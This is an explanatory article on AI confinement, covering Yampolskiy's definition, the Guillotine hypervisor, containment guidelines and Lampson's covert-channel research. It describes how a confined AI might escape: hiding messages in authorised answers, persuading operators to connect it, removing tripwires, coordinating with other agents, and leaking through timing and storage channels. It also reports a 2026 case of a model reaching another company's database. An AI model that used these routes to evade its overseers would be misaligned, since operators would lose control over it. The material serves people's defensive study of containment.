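# AI Confinement: Restricting What an AI Can Exchange with the Outside World

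## Why people have proposed confining an AI

AI confinement means running an artificial intelligence inside an environment from which it can exchange only authorised information with the outside world. Some writers call this "boxing" or "containment"; *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three terms interchangeably. Confinement was first proposed as a precaution against hypothetical computers far more intelligent than people. It is now relevant to the ordinary engineering decision of how much access a company should give its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

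People have proposed confining an AI because they cannot be sure what it will do. A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intend, and the difference may not seem dangerous. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the example of a very powerful system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He argues that people could not expect to survive alongside it in the long run. Developers also cannot always write the right goals into a system. When an AI comes out of a learning process, as today's leading systems do, its developers can influence its final state only through the starting state, the learning algorithm and the course of the training.

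Babcock and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble even from an AI with a mundane task. They cite the "basic AI drives" thesis, which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop certain subgoals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, because these help it achieve most other goals. Such an AI might copy itself onto other computers, or avoid attracting attention until its observers could no longer control it. The thesis concerned systems that did not exist in 2017, and Babcock and colleagues allow that it may be wrong. They keep it partly as a worst case, since even if false it sets a rough upper bound on how hard the problem could be.

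Much of the literature concerns superintelligence, which Chalmers (2012) defines as intelligence far above human levels. A takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In a soft takeoff, capabilities grow gradually and researchers have time to learn about them by experiment. In a hard takeoff, capabilities rise sharply once AI reaches some critical level, perhaps because an AI that is good at AI research keeps improving itself, and each improvement helps it find the next. Babcock and colleagues, writing when experts disagreed about which to expect, thought the mere possibility of self-improvement made an AI's ability to modify itself especially important to monitor and control.

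Three terms from computing recur throughout the subject. A sandbox is a software environment that limits what a program can reach, for instance by blocking its access to the network or to most of the machine's files. A channel is any path by which information crosses the boundary, whether intended or not. Engineers measure how much information has crossed in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages a sender can choose from, so ten bits allow 1,024 messages and twenty allow 1,048,576.

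Proponents of confinement argue that if nobody can yet verify an AI's goals, people should limit what it can learn and affect while they study or use it. Chalmers sorts safety measures into internal constraints, which shape the AI itself, and external constraints, which govern its relations with people. Confinement is an external constraint, since it leaves the AI's goals unchanged and is meant to make them matter less.

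### From sealed laboratories to sealed programs

Histories of the idea usually begin with the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book is mainly about nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, and in his chapter on safeguards Drexler worries most about a machine that copies itself and gets loose. One of his answers is the "sealed assembler laboratory", a thumb-sized device with a work space inside it no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors surround the work space, along with a small charge that destroys the contents if anything punctures the shell. People outside could design and test whatever they liked, including dangerous replicators, and get information out without releasing the machines.

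In the same chapter, Drexler takes a different approach to AI, expecting that people can make AI systems trustworthy by building them from many redundant parts and having them check one another. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reports in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Drexler also recommended confinement for superhuman machines. In Vinge's account, Drexler held that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use the machines' results safely.

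An AI is harder to confine than a replicator. A replicator does its damage as a physical object, so a laboratory that releases only information solves most of the problem. An AI can do damage through information alone, by what it tells people or sends to other computers. Information is also the only thing anyone wants from it, and this conflict causes nearly every later difficulty in the subject.

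Vinge himself raised the first well-known objection, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical" for a mind that thinks far faster than its keepers. Chalmers proposed creating AI inside a simulated world and watching it there. He called the ideal version, from which nothing leaks out, the "leakproof singularity". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, then treated Chalmers's ideal as a computer security problem. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), he set out to define the problem formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He traced the problem to Butler Lampson, who had asked in 1973 how to stop an ordinary program from leaking its user's data.

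Chalmers thought it almost certainly impossible to hold a superintelligence in a virtual world, and Yampolskiy thought secure confinement unlikely over the long term. Both still recommended confinement, which was consistent because neither was asking for it to be permanent. People have wanted confinement for different purposes.

### Testing, use and delay

One reason to confine an AI is to test it safely. Careful developers will want to examine a new system before they release it, but examining a system at least as capable as a person may itself be dangerous. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, starts from this concern (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks). Their later guidelines describe containment as a tool for developing systems with sturdier safety properties, and name two: value learning, in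 which an AI learns what people value and furthers it, and corrigibility, in which an AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would not need to be confined, but experience with software suggests that nobody will get them right on the first attempt, so developers will need a safe place to run early versions.

When an AI is being tested, the barrier around it must protect the test as well as the world. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap, the absence of any network connection, does not stop an AI from falsifying its results, interfering with the monitoring software or altering the hardware it runs on. They therefore want internal walls too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested tripwires, hidden checks that shut an AI down if it appears to be behaving dangerously, but an AI with full control of its own hardware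 might remove them. Internal walls could prevent the AI from reaching the tripwires or learning what they are.

Chalmers describes how the makers of AI systems could use a test in a virtual world to decide whether to keep them confined. If the systems turn out to have undesirable properties, the makers can leave them isolated. If they turn out well, the makers can remove the barriers gradually, first allowing limited communication and only later connecting the systems to the physical world and giving them access to their own code. He thought this was realistic for the early stages of AI, when it seemed reasonable to hope for an initial period of observation without loss of control.

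People have also proposed confinement as a way to use an AI's answers safely. The usual design is the oracle AI, a confined system that can only answer questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong argues that oracles are strictly safer than AIs free to act in general, but still not particularly safe, because people remain vulnerable to traps and manipulation and may come to depend on the machine.

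Researchers who are only testing an AI can record its output without acting on it, but an oracle is built to give answers that people outside will act on, perhaps every day for years. The barrier must therefore let through enough information to be useful but not enough to be dangerous. For "heavy" containment, the strictest level of their scheme, Babcock and colleagues define security by such a limit: the AI must be unable to send messages complex enough for social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking the rules that protect a system.

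Finally, confinement may gain time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Drexler had reasoned this way about nanotechnology, where he wanted tactics for containing the new machines "while we learn how to tame" them. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay version of his paper, Yampolskiy hopes only to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. The paper's abstract describes a protocol that "might delay" harm while people benefit from the superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom similarly recommends methods that limit what an AI can do, including confinement, only as a supplement to methods that shape its goals.

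These purposes have different standards of success. A barrier that a superintelligence would eventually defeat fails as a permanent solution, but it might work well for testing a weaker system for six months. Delay is useful only if someone uses the time, so the same barrier could be very useful while the field is making progress on alignment but of little use otherwise. Vinge's objection and Chalmers's doubts concern confining a superintelligence permanently. They apply less to a laboratory that wants to examine a system of roughly human ability before releasing it.

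### The price of isolation

Isolation can prevent an AI from doing useful work, so developers have a reason not to confine every AI as tightly as possible. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair the payment page of an online shop. Like most modern software, the shop's program relies on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish on public servers. In a sandbox with no network connection, the agent can read the program and rewrite parts of it, but it cannot install a missing package. Without that package the program may not run, and then the agent cannot check whether the repair works.

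The programmer has several options, each with a drawback. She can copy approved packages into the sandbox beforehand. This keeps the sandbox closed, but if the job needs a package she did not foresee, the agent stops and waits for her. She can instead let the sandbox connect only to one package server. The agent can then work through the night, but fetching a package means sending a request out as well as taking code in, so the confinement is only as secure as that server and the checks on the connection. Or she can open the network entirely, which makes the agent most capable but leaves almost no confinement.

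Babcock and colleagues worried that AI researchers would find secure containers unusable. They worried more about containers that are usable up to a point, after which a frustrated researcher breaks something essential to get around a limitation. They expected the main difficulties to be incompatibility with the tools and libraries researchers already use, and tiresome configuration. They proposed grading containment as light, medium or heavy, so that developers could match the burden to the risk, and working with researchers to find out what they need. That seems sensible, although it requires somebody to judge the risk correctly before running the tests that would reveal it.

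Competition, like convenience, discourages confinement. Chalmers observed that when financial, intellectual or military rivalry drives AI development, it may tend to ignore such constraints. A company whose agents wait for permission will be slower than one whose agents do not. Even if a developer accepts this disadvantage, confinement may fail. In 2026 an OpenAI model that had started in an environment with no internet connection ended up inside another company's production database. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Control Failure* treats this as the failure of OpenAI's simplest and strongest safeguard.

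## Yampolskiy's definition of AI confinement

In a 2012 paper, Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside world, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a "confinement authority" has authorised the exchange. An AI that breaks these restrictions has escaped.

### The clauses of the definition

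Yampolskiy wrote with superintelligence in mind, but his definition also covers present-day coding agents and AIs still in training. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) has a narrower scope. It proposes a hypervisor (a layer that runs another program and controls its access to the machine) for AI models that might threaten humanity, but only for models that have finished training and gone into use.

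The confined environment is everything on the AI's side of a boundary, which might enclose a program, a computer or a building. An operator who reads the AI's answers on a screen is outside it, even if she sits beside the machine, and so is a cleaner who walks past. Babcock and colleagues recommend identifying the channels through which an AI could leave messages for untrained staff, and warning people who work near it about actions with unexpected risks.

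Exchange covers both what comes out of the AI and what goes in, though the reason for restricting what goes in is less obvious. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists "information in-leaking" as a risk because an AI that learns about the outside world may find vulnerabilities there to exploit. Babcock and colleagues likewise want developers to work out which information to keep from an AI, and which information it could use to manipulate people. This part of the definition is hard to satisfy today because language models learn a great deal about the world from enormous amounts of internet text before anyone confines them. Their keepers can still withhold particular facts, such as how the tripwires work or who is on duty.

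A legitimate channel is a path meant to carry information, such as a text terminal, and a covert channel is one that nobody meant to carry information. Including covert channels makes the definition hard to meet, because an authority can inspect a legitimate channel but may not know that a covert one exists. Mickens and colleagues call each intended path a "port" and require the hypervisor to monitor and control every port the model can see. To prevent unintended paths, they run the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory, so that the two share very little hardware.

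Yampolskiy's definition allows an exchange if it is authorised, whether or not it is harmful. An AI therefore escapes if it smuggles out a harmless joke, but apparently not if it gives disastrous advice in reply to an authorised question.

An AI can also escape without its code leaving confinement, because exchanging a single unauthorised sentence with the outside world counts as escape. By this definition, the OpenAI model had already escaped before it reached the other company's database.

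### What changed from Lampson's problem

Lampson's problem was about confidentiality. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes its three parties as a customer, a service program and the program's owner. Suppose a company uses another firm's program to calculate its employees' taxes. The company, as the customer, has to give the program everyone's salary. The program has to send its owner a bill for the work, but the owner must not learn the salaries. Lampson asked whether anyone could guarantee that the salaries stayed secret while the program remained fully useful.

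Lampson's confinement protects a customer's data from a program's owner, while Yampolskiy's protects the world from the program itself. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Lampson wanted to confine a program "so that it cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller". The caller is the customer, and the program can safely tell the customer anything because the data was the customer's to begin with. The same exception would be dangerous with an AI, because its caller is the person who puts questions to it, who is also the person it could most easily deceive. Yampolskiy's definition therefore has no exception for the caller, and an exchange with the operator needs authorisation like any other.

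Lampson's program also has a willing partner outside in its owner, who wants the salaries and may have written the program, so the two can share a code. An AI may have nobody waiting for its messages, which would make secret codes less useful to it and plain persuasion more useful.

A further difference is that Lampson's customer knows what the secret is. The company can point to the column of salaries. An AI's keepers have no such column, as a formal version of the definition makes clear. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) builds on both Lampson and Yampolskiy, and treats an AI as a machine that computes a function f, turning each input x that it can process into an output f(x). The machine is "contained" if it meets two conditions:

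- The way it computes f neither encodes nor entails a leak of classified information.
- For every input x, the output f(x) neither encodes nor entails such a leak.

The first condition concerns what the machine gives away while it works, and the second concerns its answers. Both assume that somebody has already decided which information is classified. Salaries are easy to classify. For a capable AI, somebody would have to decide which facts and arguments are too dangerous to let out, possibly on subjects the AI understands better than they do. Classifying everything would not solve the problem. Following Chalmers, the same paper points out that a machine completely shut away in a virtual world cannot help with any problem in the real one.

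### Confinement and other safety measures

Yampolskiy's definition of AI confinement concerns only the information that passes between an AI and the outside world. Some accounts use the term more broadly, as another name for capability control, which includes every method of limiting what an AI can do.

Guillotine combines confinement with several other measures, which helps show how they differ. It has six isolation levels. At "standard", the model can receive any input and send any output through the ports, subject to the hypervisor's general restrictions. At "probation", administrators restrict its inputs or outputs, or record more of what it does. At "severed", the model can't use any ports, but its processors stay on so that people can examine it. These three levels are degrees of confinement. The other three are kill switches. The first cuts the power and disconnects the cables, the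 second damages the cables so that someone must replace them, and the third destroys the installation by fire, flood or other means.

Unlike a kill switch, which stops an AI from running, confinement allows it to keep running. A kill switch also partly depends on confinement, since turning off a machine does not stop a copy that has already escaped from it.

Monitoring means watching an AI, which need not involve restricting it. A company could closely watch an agent that has an open internet connection, or seal an AI in a box and never look at it. In Guillotine, the hypervisor passes its observations to a separate detector, which determines whether the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues leave the detector's design open and call the definition of rogue behaviour "a subtle matter". Monitoring can also weaken confinement. Babcock and colleagues note that an alarm system may need to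 censor the details of what set it off, presumably because those details would otherwise carry some of the AI's output to a human reader.

Other measures limit an AI's abilities inside the boundary. Guillotine prevents a model from creating new executable code while it runs, so that it cannot use that code to improve itself. Yampolskiy's definition does not require this, because an AI that rewrites itself has not necessarily exchanged information with anyone. Babcock and colleagues, who include Yampolskiy, want internal walls that restrict some of what an AI does inside the boundary. What they described in 2017 is therefore broader than what Yampolskiy defined in 2012, even though they use "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably.

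Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, define confinement as restrictions built into an AI's hardware or software that limit its influence on the world, so that it does not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Barrett and Baum's wider category, "containment", also includes other AIs holding a dangerous one in check and measures taken by the rest of society.

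Confinement can fail under one definition and hold under the other. An AI that secretly sends one email has escaped in Yampolskiy's sense, but confinement in Barrett and Baum's sense has held if the AI comes nowhere near dominating the world. If an AI achieved domination entirely through authorised exchanges, their confinement would have failed even though the AI had not escaped in his sense. Barrett and Baum's definition is closer to what people fear, but Yampolskiy's is easier to apply, because an engineer can check a log for unauthorised traffic, whereas nobody can tell from one day's events whether an AI is on its way to world domination.

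Their paper also uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce an accident, to show how confinement relates to alignment. Catastrophe requires six conditions at once, including that containment fails and that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail. In this model, either reliable containment or safe goals would prevent catastrophe even if the other safeguard failed. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that confinement may not always help, citing an argument that connecting an AI to the world could sometimes make it safer. They reply that keeping it disconnected would still be confinement.

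### Hard cases

Securing a model against theft is the hardest of these measures to separate from confinement. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. Suppose an employee copies the weights of a confined AI onto a disk and sells them. Information has crossed the boundary without permission, and the buyer can run the model without restrictions. But Yampolskiy's definition is about what the AI exchanges, so read literally, it doesn't count the theft as an escape unless the AI talked the employee into it. Investigators might find the same evidence in either case and have to work out whether the theft was the AI's idea.

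Mickens and colleagues treat weight theft as a different problem from sandboxing a malicious AI, which makes practical sense because a defense against one may not work against the other. Llama 3.1, one of the models they mention, has 405 billion parameters, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A limit on outgoing traffic could stop someone from sending that much over a network but still let through a short, dangerous message. A locked door may stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, but it wouldn't block the message. A developer who wants confinement to protect the world still needs to prevent theft, because the world is no safer if a person takes the AI out than if it escapes on its own.

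The most important case for the definition is an authorised answer that persuades its reader to do something harmful. Suppose a city asks a confined AI how to reduce the cost of its water supply. The AI recommends a cheaper treatment process and argues for it so well that the engineers adopt it, and people fall ill. Under the definition, the AI has not escaped, because the authority approved the question and, after reading it in full, the reply, so there was no unauthorised exchange.

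Small changes to the story would make it an escape under the definition. If the reply also contained a hidden message, the AI would have escaped through an authorised channel, because the authority approved only the visible content. If the reply persuaded an engineer to connect the AI to the internet without permission, the AI's use of that connection would be an escape. The definition misses only the simplest version, in which the AI says something openly and it causes harm because people believe it.

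One could reply that the city authorised only good advice. The definition would then match people's intentions, but nobody could tell whether the AI had escaped without knowing whether its advice was sound, or perhaps whether it was sincere. People proposed confinement because they could not reliably judge such things.

Writers on confinement differ on whether a harmful reply means the confinement failed. In his essay, Yampolskiy says the purpose of sealing up a superintelligence is to prevent "any harm to humankind", and by that standard the city's confinement failed. Babcock and colleagues would also see a failure at their strictest level if the reply was complex enough to manipulate its readers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, however, treats manipulation as a danger that remains under confinement. Schroeder de Witt argues more generally that limiting how much information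 leaks need not limit the harm it does, so designers may need to limit the harm separately.

The narrower reading seems better. It keeps confinement as something engineers can test, provided that nobody mistakes a confined AI for a harmless one.

Yampolskiy's definition concerns a single entity and does not settle where to draw the boundary when there are several. Suppose that two AI agents, isolated from the outside world, leave notes for each other in a shared folder. If one boundary surrounds them both, they can exchange notes freely because nothing crosses it, but if each has its own boundary, every note needs authorisation. Schroeder de Witt criticises the definition for restricting one agent without considering confined agents that coordinate. Mickens and colleagues draw a boundary around each model. A Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself whenever it connects to another computer,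 and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, so that dangerous models cannot work together on improving themselves. Developers who want agents to work in teams could not accept that rule. They would have to treat the team as the confined entity and monitor what it sends out.

A public chatbot satisfies the definition if it exchanges information only through conversations with its users, much as a model at Guillotine's "standard" level is formally under isolation. But the company that runs it has authorised millions of strangers to tell it anything and act on its replies, which they can carry anywhere, including to another AI. Asking what the boundary still prevents is therefore more informative than asking whether the chatbot meets the definition. If the chatbot has no other tools, the boundary prevents it from acting directly on other computers, but little else. If the company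 adds a web browser, the boundary prevents even less.

### Who the confinement authority is

If a developer authorises its AI to use the whole internet, send email and run programs on any computer that will accept them, hardly any exchange is unauthorised, so by this definition the AI can hardly escape. An AI that was permitted to do everything would count as perfectly confined, although it would be entirely free. How well an AI is confined therefore depends on how well the authority decides what to permit, and the definition does not specify who the authority is or how it should decide.

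Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine to have seven human administrators, whom they trust only partially. At least five must agree to loosen a model's isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. Any three careful administrators can therefore block a loosening, since only four votes remain. The rule is meant to hold even if the AI manipulates some of the seven. It protects less well against honest mistakes, because five well-meaning administrators can all be wrong, especially if they rely on the same misleading test results.

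Seven administrators also cannot read everything a busy model sends and receives. In Guillotine, the model must ask the hypervisor for access to any device, and the hypervisor carries out the request if it seems reasonable. Software therefore makes most of the decisions, under settings that people have chosen. If the software allows an exchange that the administrators would have refused, it is unclear whether the authority authorised it. A developer could reasonably call this either an escape or the result of a badly written rule, and after an accident might prefer to describe it as a bad rule.

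For many AI systems, the authority is the company that built them, which also earns money by giving them more access. Mickens and colleagues would take part of the decision away from such companies. They want laws that require potentially dangerous models to run on hypervisors like theirs, with inspectors visiting to check that the hardware is intact and the kill switches work. The inspectors would check the barrier, but the administrators would still largely decide what to let through it.

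## Covert channels and Lampson's rules for closing them

Computer scientists were studying unnoticed channels long before anyone tried to confine an AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examined how a borrowed program, such as the payroll program, could pass its customer's data to its owner. Lampson called the borrowed program the "service".

The service can harm its customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the data. A customer who gets wrong results has evidence for a claim against the owner, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Designers in 1973 already knew how to stop a program from reading files it had no right to, but that does not help when the program needs the confidential data to do its work.

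Lampson wanted a method that would work on any program, so that nobody would have to inspect a program or trust its author. He accepted that some honest programs might stop working under confinement, as long as no program could leak information.

### Three kinds of channel

Lampson listed seven ways the service could leak data. In the simplest, the service stores the data until its owner next runs it. He sorted the other six into three kinds of channel.

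A storage channel is a place where the service can write something that an unconfined program can later read. The service might copy the salaries into a file in its owner's directory for him to read later. A temporary file would also work, even if the system deletes it when the job ends, as long as the owner reads it before then. Lampson's least obvious example is the lock that stops one program from reading a file while another is writing to it. The lock can serve as storage because one program can set it and another can test it.

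Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill. The service could choose an amount that also encodes something about the salaries. If the customer will accept any number of cents, the last two digits alone can carry one of a hundred messages. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more.

Lampson's example of a covert channel, one not meant to carry information at all, is the load on the system. Many people shared each large computer in 1973, so a program that worked the machine hard slowed down everyone else's, and a program belonging to the owner could detect the slowdown. Other people's work would make the signal noisy, but a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect is not zero.

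Yampolskiy writes in his essay that Lampson defined two types of channel, legitimate and covert, but this omits Lampson's third type, storage. The omission makes little difference to Yampolskiy's definition of AI confinement, because an unauthorised exchange through a shared file is an escape whichever type of channel the file counts as. It matters more to an engineer, because Lampson thought an operating system could prevent the misuse of storage by fairly simple means once its designers had found all of it. He spent most of his effort on the other two types.

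### Memory, isolation and trust

Yampolskiy lists four "Laws of Confinement" from Lampson's note. Lampson began with another requirement, that a confined program be memoryless, meaning it can't keep information from one call to the next. This blocks the simplest leak, in which the program saves one customer's data and returns it when the program's owner calls it, but it doesn't stop a program from leaking data while it runs. The requirement was easy to enforce with the programming languages of the time, and a payroll program loses almost nothing by it, since last month's salaries are in the company's own records.

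Lampson's next rule is total isolation: "a confined program shall make no calls on any other program". A call is any transfer of control that the program causes. A memoryless program that also obeys this rule cannot leak, because it cannot cause anything to happen outside itself.

Hardly any program can obey the rule of total isolation. Programs depend on what Lampson called the supervisor, now usually called the operating system, to open files, allot memory and share out processor time. Forbidding a program to request these services would not be enough, because the supervisor also intervenes without being asked, for instance to move data between memory and disk, and the load channel works through such interventions. *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) describes a totally isolated process as one that outputs no results and needs no processor, storage or network.

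Lampson relaxed the rule by observing that confinement is a constraint someone imposes when running a program, not a property of the program itself, so a customer can also impose it on other programs the service calls. Under his transitivity rule, a confined program may call a program the customer doesn't trust only if that program is confined too. If the payroll service calls a currency converter, the converter can't write to its own author's files either. This stops the service from leaking data through the programs it calls, while still letting programmers build on one another's work.

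The chain of confined programs has to end at the supervisor, which cannot itself be confined. The customer therefore has to trust it not to leak the data or help another program leak it. Even an honest supervisor could leave a channel open through carelessness, so its designers would have to list every possible channel and block each one.

Lampson believed that the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", so identifying them all was possible in principle. But he doubted that there was any rigorous way to do so in a system of even moderate complexity. Testers can check that a file lock works as designed, but to discover that it is also a channel, someone has to think of an effect its designers did not intend. Lampson's own list shows the difficulty, since he credited the lock and system load examples to a colleague at Bell Labs, A. G. Fraser, and treated the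 list as complete only for the sake of argument.

### Masking and enforcement

Lampson left it to the supervisor to close storage channels. For example, the supervisor can close the file-lock channel by giving the confined program a private copy of the file, so that nobody else can tell whether the program is reading it. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, which means that the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them.

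Masking the bill means that the customer writes it, so the owner learns from it only what the customer chose to include. Lampson admitted that this seems absurd at first, but the owner can refuse the job if the price is wrong. Industrial purchasing works the same way. A vendor publishes its prices, and the buyer sends an order with the total filled in.

Masking works only if the customer can calculate the price. Schroeder de Witt considers a customer who cannot, because the billing routine is part of a complicated proprietary program that she can neither run herself nor have certified. If she can tell only that a bill looks roughly right, the service can hide information in the exact amount, so masking no longer guarantees confinement.

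An AI's answers are even harder to mask, because a person who could determine them in advance would have no reason to ask the AI anything. Lampson exempted what the service told its caller, but Yampolskiy did not.

Lampson's last rule, enforcement, applies masking to covert channels. The customer specifies how the program's activity should look from outside, and the supervisor makes the program conform by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. A payroll job might always take an hour and use the disk at the same steady rate, whether the company has fifty employees or five thousand. Someone watching the load would learn nothing about the company, but the smallest customer would wait as long as the largest. Lampson called the method "conceptually straightforward" but conceded that its cost might be high. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit the capacity of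 the covert channels.

### The cost of hiding time

*A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Lipner, 1975) proposed closing storage channels with a formal security policy like those that military systems were adopting. Such a policy labels every file and program with a level of secrecy and forbids a program cleared for secret material from writing to anything less secret. The payroll service could then read the salaries but not copy them into a file that the service's owner could open.

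Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied that one of the two rules Lipner had endorsed for storage could open a new channel, because other programs might detect that a file had been created even if they could not read it.

Lipner traced the remaining covert channels to the perception of time. A program can detect that another program is busy because its own work takes longer than usual. His remedy was to give each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, so that it couldn't detect delays caused by others. Purdue University's lecture notes *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* point out that users can also tell time from outside the system, so an owner with a wristwatch can time the program without the virtual clock.

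Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University teaching slides, 2007). He thought closing the covert channel might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

Timing channels can be fast enough to matter, although some engineers hoped otherwise. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics operating system, recalls in *Timing Channels* (1990) that he told a colleague in about 1976 that such channels would be too slow. A few days later, the colleague returned with two programs that exchanged typed text through a timing channel at the speed of a teletype, on a machine that many other people were using.

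Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel, because one program may have to wait depending on what another does. To close the channel through processor time, the system would have to assign time slots in advance and leave unused slots idle. If ten programs had equal slots and only one had work to do, it would get a tenth of the processor's time and the rest would be wasted. Lipner's penalty is hard to avoid because computers are efficient largely when programs can use the resources others leave free, and each program can then observe how much is free.

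### The search for a complete list

Later researchers changed Lampson's vocabulary, which can make the literature confusing. In 1982 Richard Kemmerer divided channels into overt ones, which use objects meant to hold data, such as files and buffers, and covert ones, which use anything else programs can observe, such as locks and busy signals. He then divided covert channels into storage and timing channels. Millen added in his 1999 review, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, that specialists had come to treat Lampson's legitimate channels as a case of "information hiding", in which two parties are allowed to communicate but hide forbidden content in their messages.

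| Example | Lampson's term | Later term |
|---|---|---|
| A file the owner can read | Storage channel | Overt channel |
| A file lock | Storage channel | Covert storage channel |
| The load on the system | Covert channel | Covert timing channel |
| A message hidden in the bill | Legitimate channel | Information hiding |

Kemmerer also proposed the shared resource matrix, a systematic way to search for channels. An analyst gives each shared resource a row and each basic operation a column, then marks in each cell whether the operation can modify the resource, reveal something about it, or both. If a confined program can modify a resource and an unconfined one can detect the change, the analyst has found a possible channel. An analyst would quickly find a file lock this way. However, the matrix covers only the resources someone has entered, and Crowell and colleagues describe it as providing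 better assurance but no guarantee.

Covert channels do not divide cleanly into storage and timing channels. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, argued that some have aspects of both. The standard example is the arm that moves across a disk to read it. The arm's position is stored information, as in a storage channel, but other programs learn it by timing their own requests.

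Wray presented a method for constructing every channel with timing characteristics. He argued that, together with Kemmerer's matrix, it could find all the channels in a computer system. That would answer Lampson's doubt if the analyst's description of the system were complete, but Lampson had reason to fear it would not be.

A complete list would also go out of date. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, defines a covert channel as one that transfers information in violation of the system's security policy. The same path may therefore be covert under one policy and permitted under another. Design changes can also remove or introduce channels. For example, if programs draw memory from a common pool, each can detect how much the others are using, but giving each program a fixed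 share removes that channel. Analysts therefore have to check for channels again whenever the designers alter the system.

Early automated tools for finding covert channels traced how information could flow through a formal description of a system. They often reported channels that did not exist, which researchers called "formal flows". Programmers also disliked writing the formal descriptions, and Millen says they used the tools only a few times. Some designers tried to weaken channels without finding them all. One technique, "fuzzy time", adds small random errors to the system's clock. Another delays every request to the operating system by a fixed amount. An administrator can increase the delay until the leak is as slow as she wants, but this slows the rest of the system too.

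It was never clear how often anyone used covert channels outside demonstrations. A spy would have to plant a program to find sensitive data and send it out slowly without setting off alarms, and would need a second program to receive it. Millen reports that the question of whether anyone had used them in practice was open for years, until Bob Morris answered "Yes" at a workshop. Millen gives no examples or numbers, so his review shows that the threat was more than theoretical, but not that it was common.

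### Noninterference

Noninterference is an attempt to define the absence of leaks without listing channels. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory began, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the definition in a 1982 paper, which Purdue University's *Noninterference* teaches by way of a comparison. Take any sequence of commands w that the payroll service and its owner might give to a computer. Let w′ be the same sequence with all the service's commands deleted, and let view(w) be everything the owner sees when the computer carries out w. The service does not interfere with the owner if, for every possible w,

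view(w) = view(w′).

In other words, the owner sees exactly what he would have seen if the service had done nothing. The definition covers files, locks and bills, as well as any unforeseen channel that changes view(w).

That condition is also the definition's main weakness. Noninterference applies to a mathematical model of a computer, and if the model includes what the owner sees but not when he sees it, a system can satisfy the definition and still leak information through the timing of its outputs.

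*seL4* (2013) proves a variant of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code that implement a kernel, the core of an operating system. This variant lets information pass between parts of a system only by approved routes, such as through a malware filter. The proof covers the code itself, so a programming mistake in those lines cannot invalidate it, but it assumes that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code and the start-up code are correct.

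The theorem "doesn't cover timing channels", as the developers at NICTA, an Australian research organisation, put it in 2013 slides. Trustworthy Systems' *Stop the leaks* calls timing channels the major remaining threat. Forty years after Lampson's note, researchers had rigorously closed the channels he considered manageable but were still working on those he thought would take a lot of resources to close. Similarly, the labels in HiStar, an experimental operating system that Crowell and colleagues reviewed in 2013, eliminated obvious storage channels but left timing channels open.

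Noninterference can also be too strict. Suppose one secret user writes a message in bits and another supplies a random bit for each. The system flips each message bit whose random bit is 1 and sends the result to an ordinary user. If the random bits are fair, the ordinary user learns nothing about the message. The system still fails the noninterference test, because the ordinary user would have seen something else without the secret users' commands.

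David Sutherland's alternative, nondeducibility, requires only that the ordinary user be unable to rule out any possible secret. The scrambled message passes, since any original message could have produced what he sees. But it would still pass if the "random" bit were 0 in 99 cases out of 100, even though the ordinary user could then read about 99% of the message correctly. The two definitions agree for deterministic systems with one secret and one ordinary user. In more realistic systems, the designer has to choose between a test that rejects good encryption and one that accepts bad encryption.

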